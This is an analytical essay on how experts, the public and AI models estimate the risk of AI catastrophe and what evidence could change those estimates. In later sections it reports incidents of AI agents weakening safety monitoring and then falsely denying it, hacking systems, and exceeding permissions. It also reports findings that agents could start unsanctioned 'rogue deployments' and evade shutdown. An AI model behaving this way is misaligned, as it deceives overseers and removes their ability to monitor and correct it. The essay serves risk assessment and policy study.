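In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several pollsters have since used the same sentence. 70% of American voters agreed with it in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. At the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed before anyone had spoken. AI improved a lot between these polls, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A more likely explanation is that the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

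The safety leaders are an even more selected group. Most people who devote their careers to preventing an AI catastrophe do so because they already think one is fairly likely. The 25% figure is good evidence of what people in the field believe, but it can't show what an open-minded person would conclude after studying the subject, because those who studied it and stopped worrying are mostly not in the group.

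Choosing AI researchers instead doesn't obviously remove the bias. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who build AI for a living may underestimate its dangers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field attracts people who overestimate AI's power. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference between the two groups' estimates may therefore partly reflect whom they associate with, as well as what they know. In the MIT study, experts could nominate themselves, and they rated only the risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues think both practices could have raised the estimates.

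Grace and colleagues did more than most to avoid this problem. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, kept the description of the survey vague, and offered $50. Only 15% replied, which is normal for a survey of this size, and checks found no large differences between those who replied and those who didn't. But their 5% estimate is three years old and predates most of the progress that has worried people since.

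### An hour with Nate Soares

Kestin and Soares also tested how far an audience's estimates would move. At the Harvard event, Soares first spent 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

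The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was because people could only choose among seven ranges. The mean rose from about 50% to 57%. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one.

The 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Their confidence also rose most. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

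The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the talk, the long discussion after it, and any awkwardness about telling the speaker he hadn't persuaded them (though the survey was anonymous, which should have helped). It isn't irrational for newcomers to change their minds after hearing an argument, but no one has repeated the evening with an equally able sceptic. If that would have moved newcomers 12 points the other way, their estimates mostly reflect which speaker they happened to hear first.

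### Percentages and odds

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of the question about extinction, chosen at random:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
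| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, as in the 2022 survey. This is the same mistake as judging a blackout followed by a new law more likely than a blackout. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference.

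A factor of two is small compared with the 600,000-fold drop that titotal pointed out. College graduates' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the tournament's organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. The first survey had 912 graduates, and their median for extinction from any cause was 5%. In the follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands tails and 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes US president. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million.

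The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A better test would show some people the same examples as percentages and others a list of odds with nothing rarer than 1 in 100. Either way, the graduates can't have had a settled probability in mind.

Cutting every expert estimate by a factor of 600,000 would be a mistake. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to their AI researchers, but that training in mathematics may reduce it. Practised forecasters do use very small percentages when they think them right, as the tournament's superforecasters did when they gave 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. Still, nobody seems to have tried the odds format on AI researchers, though the experiment would be easy to run.

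Answers from the public can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports two online samples of over 200 people each, who chose from the same list of options. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. A median can shift this much if some answers cluster near 1% and others near zero, with a slight majority in one cluster in the first sample and in the other cluster in the second.

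Even professionals can lose track of what a question means. One question in an earlier LEAP survey asked people to predict what the panel would say. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, and later corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

### Slow and rapid progress

An estimate also depends on what people assume about the years before the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts to suppose that progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is still only a capable assistant, or that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are their medians for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity:

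| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Consider one person who held the middle column's views and thought that only these two scenarios were possible. To get from 1% and 5% to an overall 2%, they would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

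If the news then convinced them that progress would be rapid, their estimate would rise from 2% to 5% even if their opinion of how dangerous such AI is stayed the same. Medians from a group don't combine this neatly, but the direction is the same. Some of the disagreement between published estimates is therefore about how soon AI will advance, and events will settle it within a few years.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about precautions. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which should raise the estimates. The LEAP experts had no such instruction and could factor in possible government action. In the MIT study, assuming cost-effective precautions lowered the average estimate for the top risk, dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts had to imagine what those precautions would be, so two experts who both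 answered 12% may have had different policies in mind.

### Estimates from AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) avoids some of the problems with surveys. It uses the four top-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, with no more than one per model family. The first four were Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Each week, each model runs its own web searches, reads what it finds, and gives its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four models' estimates.

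The models answer more questions, more often, than any human panel would. They give forecasts for dates from six months ahead to 2100 and for disasters of many sizes. They also forecast the top score on Epoch's index six months ahead, and then estimate how the risk would change if progress were faster than they expect. In September, every model raised its estimate for 2030 when it assumed a score at the upper quartile of its own forecast, and the group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. The institute takes the numbers seriously mainly because the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-term questions, but for AI systems and humans alike, accuracy on those questions is little evidence of accuracy about catastrophes.

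A weekly series could be more useful for its changes than for its level. If the models overstate the risk by the same amount each week, a sudden rise would still reflect new information. But the models change as better ones come out. For 2050, their estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. If a new model with the same estimate as Opus 5 had replaced GPT-6 Astra, the published figure would have dropped below 4% without any new information about the risk. Readers can only distinguish new information from a change of models by following each model separately.

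The four models are also less varied than their number suggests, since OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic made the other two. Kauk's much larger sample has a similar problem, because its 241 models came from 33 developers. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers in 2023, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones did. This agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from 241 people who had each studied the question independently.

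They aren't, as Kauk points out. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and in 18% of the answers the explanation mentioned surveys, forecasters, researchers or the like. Statisticians can work out how much such overlap costs. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r with one another, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

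n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nobody knows r for these models. If it were 0.5, the 241 would be equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and AIRO's four to 1.6. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help.

However, the models don't simply repeat what people have said. AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' 2% for nearly the same outcome, although the models could search the web. In Kauk's study, estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates to see whether they still give similar numbers. Until someone does, AIRO's estimate is best treated as one more forecast with an unknown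 bias, and the agreement of 241 models as a summary of what people had already written.

### The disagreement that remains

The safety leaders and the LEAP experts probably disagree less than their headline figures of 25% and 5% suggest, because they answered different questions. Much of the gap disappears when the questions are made more alike, since the LEAP figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15% if AI progress is rapid. This adjustment narrows the gap too much, because the safety leaders' median date for an even chance of AI that could do over 90% of today's jobs was 2033, later than in LEAP's rapid scenario. The two figures also still cover different outcomes.

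The spread within each group is harder to explain. The 59 safety leaders all answered the same question, had similar careers and knew many of the same people, yet their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some understood "disempowerment" differently, but that can't account for the whole spread, and neither can their views on how soon AI will arrive. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only 0.25, so expected arrival dates explain about 6% of the variation.

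People on both sides of this disagreement sincerely hold their views, but selection affects how many from each side take part in a survey, and therefore where the median falls. An organiser who invited more sceptics would get a lower median without any new evidence about AI.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists among the LEAP forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections in time.

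## Whether evidence before a catastrophe could settle the dispute

People who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe can predict now what will happen over the next few years and say how the outcomes would change their estimates. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to do this, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

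### Looking for questions that would change minds

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and came mostly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community. The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world income below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI could take permanent control of a large and prosperous human population without meeting that definition.

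Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and each group could summarise the other's case well.

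The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best question for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. These are the answers of two participants, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

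| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, and a "no" would bring them closer. To work out what to expect overall, Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise between the two forecasts of a "yes", about 22%:

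0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer should therefore close the gap by about one point. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.2 points for this pair, apparently because they measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied that percentage to the ordinary gap.)

Even that one point depends on the compromise. On Yael's own figures, the average later estimate is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, which is 22.9%, the same as now. Anyone with consistent beliefs must expect their later estimate to equal their current one on average, because if they expected new evidence to lower it, they should lower it already. Likewise, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise it to 1%.

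Learning the answer to a single question can still close a large gap between two people if they disagree mainly about that answer. In an invented example from the study, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, and would nearly agree about the risk. The study found no question that had this effect for the typical sceptic and concerned participant, so most of their disagreement must be about what happens later.

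### Different dates and different habits of thought

The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which also included the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
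| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned participants and the sceptics both gave a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance at more than 95% of economically relevant work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected that physical tasks, slow adoption and the many jobs that still needed people would delay this change.

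Sceptics thought humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, while concerned participants thought it would survive only if a long series went right. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and AI alignment researchers for the concerned group. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if leading alignment researchers became much less worried.

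Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics could point to the past. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign of a weak argument. This is a fair point, but the same forecasters underestimated AI progress, so their doubts about an argument that assumes rapid progress deserve less weight than usual.

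### Better questions, later answers

In a second project, described in *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions by individually interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then judged some of the 75 resulting questions. Each question they judged got a score from zero to 100%, where 100% would mean that its answer revealed whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

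The superforecasters' highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it, with experts then finding that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. Among questions for 2030, both groups ranked first whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The most informative question for the concerned experts, at 14.7%, was whether there will still be no AI in 2070 that is both generally capable and aligned.

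One person can change these averages a lot. One superforecaster gave the 2030 question about shutting people out a 0.5% chance of a "yes", but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. The eight superforecasters had also taken part in the earlier study, so the two projects aren't independent evidence of what sceptics think.

Questions from the interviews that were due to be answered by 2030 were about nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites. But the experts' average score was only 0.6% for questions about 2030, compared with 5.9% for those about later decades. If dangerous AI arrives as soon as many of the experts fear, much of the most useful evidence would come too late.

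The answers to several questions together could change forecasts more than the answer to one. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four questions. Their average estimate of the risk, initially 0.94%, would rise to about 10% if all four bad outcomes happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. These sceptics could therefore come to agree with Hubinger's 10%, but only after something terrible had happened.

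### What has happened since

One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, and it already has. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a problem on the list, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The median sceptic had given AI a 20% chance of solving one of the listed problems and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics made the better forecast. The result should hardly affect the dispute, because the sceptics had said that a "yes" would leave their estimate of the risk near 0.1%, and the concerned group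 had said it would leave theirs at 20%.

One of the questions in *Conditional Trees* appears to have resolved as "yes". It does so if, among other possibilities, a leading AI company reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. The superforecasters had given a "yes" a 32% chance and said that it would lead them, on average, to roughly triple their estimate of the risk. The experts had given it 66% and would raise their estimate by only about a tenth. Nobody seems to have asked the superforecasters whether they have changed their estimate, and they may reasonably keep it the same if they had a more serious incident in mind.

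The question of whether an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown remains open. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. This partly meets the conditions for a "yes", but the agents would also have to be able to acquire resources and evade people who try to switch them off.

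Another question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it seeks power. The question counts hacking as power-seeking. Some of OpenAI's agents have hacked other systems, but stopping one agent isn't clearly the same as disabling the model that runs it. Because of this wording, sceptics and concerned participants could disagree about whether the same event had settled the question.

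### Do small incidents predict large ones?

The case of the deceptive agent was one of a series of incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's agents went beyond what people had asked or allowed them to do, and in some cases entered computer systems without permission or interfered with monitoring. The known harm was small compared with any catastrophe. Astronomers can learn about large asteroids by counting smaller ones, which raises the question of whether AI researchers could learn about catastrophes by counting smaller incidents.

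To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from smaller incidents, forecasters would need a consistent count of those incidents. A rise in disclosed incidents could mean that AI agents are behaving worse, that people are using many more of them, or that companies are looking harder and reporting more. Forecasters would also need to know how quickly incidents become rarer as the harm increases. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents a year that each cost at least $10,000. If incidents became ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in cost, one costing at least $10 billion would happen about once in 1,000 years. If they became only 6.3 times rarer, one would happen about every 63 years. Nobody has good enough records to tell these patterns apart, and companies replace their models so often that last year's pattern may not apply to this year's agents.

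Most importantly, small incidents would need to have the same causes as a catastrophe to show how likely one is. Asteroids of all sizes obey the same laws of motion. But an AI agent may disable a monitoring program because it gets in the way of a task, whereas many people fear an AI that has its own aims and behaves well until nobody can stop it. Better training could prevent the first kind of behavior without preventing the second. The AI they fear might even cause fewer incidents as it became more dangerous, so a fall in incidents would not necessarily mean that the risk had fallen.

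The count is more useful if the main danger is carelessness. Much the same over-persistence that leads an agent to damage a test server could do far more damage if the agent had access to a power grid. Even then, a disaster that killed many people might be far from an existential catastrophe, because people could switch the agents off and repair the damage.

Both sides can fit incidents like these into what they already believed. In 2023 the participants discussed how they would react if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A sceptic, alias James, said the answer to whether AI could do this might be "Yes, but only barely", and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants said the finding would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others said it would reassure them by showing that evaluators could catch such behaviour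 in time. OpenAI's disclosures can support any of these readings, since the agents did things that people had warned about and the company noticed.

An event should change an estimate of the risk only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose AI agents had a 90% chance of disobeying instructions or deceiving people outside artificial tests if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should raise that estimate only to 11.1% after seeing such incidents. The incidents should have a larger effect on people who had thought agents would not behave this way.

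The published surveys don't show whether the incidents changed anyone's estimate, because none covered the same people before and after the disclosures. LEAP's experts gave their figures in May and June, and the weekly AIRO forecasts began only in September.

### Why survival so far says little

Humanity's survival of every technology so far is weak evidence against even an enormous risk, though some people take comfort from it. Imagine 1,000 planets where a new technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone within a century, and 1,000 safer planets where the chance is 1%. A century later, people are still alive on about 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones, and all of them can say that the technology has never killed everyone. If you knew only that you lived on one of the surviving planets, you should think there was about a 66% chance that it was one of the safer ones,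 up from 50%. Some philosophers think the evidence is weaker still, because survivors could not have observed anything else.

Past survival is also weak evidence about a danger that people have not yet faced. Most of the concern is about AI more capable than any that exists, so years of living with weaker systems do not test that danger. Neither does surviving earlier technologies, which could not make plans or improve their own design. The concerned participants in 2023 preferred a comparison with large mammals, many of which had survived for a long time before humans arrived and then died out. The comparison is imperfect because people design AI to be useful and can retrain it when it misbehaves, whereas those mammals had no such control over humans.

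Near misses are more informative than survival alone, because people usually live to investigate them. If an agent almost escaped its developers' control, investigators could learn which safeguards failed and which held. But they would also need to know how close it came to escaping, which depends on what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on weak evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to prevent serious harm.

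The risk during the wait matters most here. Suppose good evidence will arrive in five years. Until then, a government could take a precaution that costs 1 unit, while the catastrophe it would prevent costs 1,000. The precaution is worth taking now if, without it, the catastrophe has more than a 0.1% chance of happening or becoming unavoidable before the evidence arrives. Two people could agree that the risk by 2100 is 10% and still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects years of smaller accidents first and the other expects little warning.

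A government can ease the dilemma by choosing reversible precautions, funding research that produces evidence sooner, and deciding in advance how it will respond to particular events. London's flood planners could set their responses in advance because they had a water level to measure, but for AI, people would first have to agree on what to monitor.

### Observations that should change an estimate

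The 2023 study offers some candidates. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. These are the medians for what they would think if each event happened by 2030:

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 0.21% | 30% |
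| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 0.30% | 32% |
| Major powers are at war with each other for at least a year | 0.20% | 40% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second about ten times as large | 1.3% | 17% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 0.10% | 2% |
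| Governments enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 0.09% | 9% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 0.05% | 10% |

Some of these answers are fragile. The concerned participants gave a median of 37% after spending about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, but 17% after spending about an hour on a very similar version. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have expected a disaster to frighten governments into acting, while others took it as a sign that people had already lost control. Participants also disagreed about whether other changes would be signs of higher or lower risk. Of the 22, ten thought a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference.

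The two groups agreed most clearly about the speed of AI development. Both would worry more if AI began to improve itself quickly, and would worry less if investment collapsed. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, so a clear result from those tests should matter to people with very different views.

The causes of incidents should count for more than their number. If outside investigators found that a capable agent had deliberately hidden a long-term plan from its developers, a sceptic should raise their estimate of the risk more than they would after another case of an agent pursuing its task too stubbornly. Several years of increasingly capable and independent agents with no such finding should lower a worried person's estimate, as long as investigators would probably have found such a plan if it existed. METR was not confident of that when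 it reviewed Anthropic's methods in October 2026, so better detection methods would make both good and bad results more informative.
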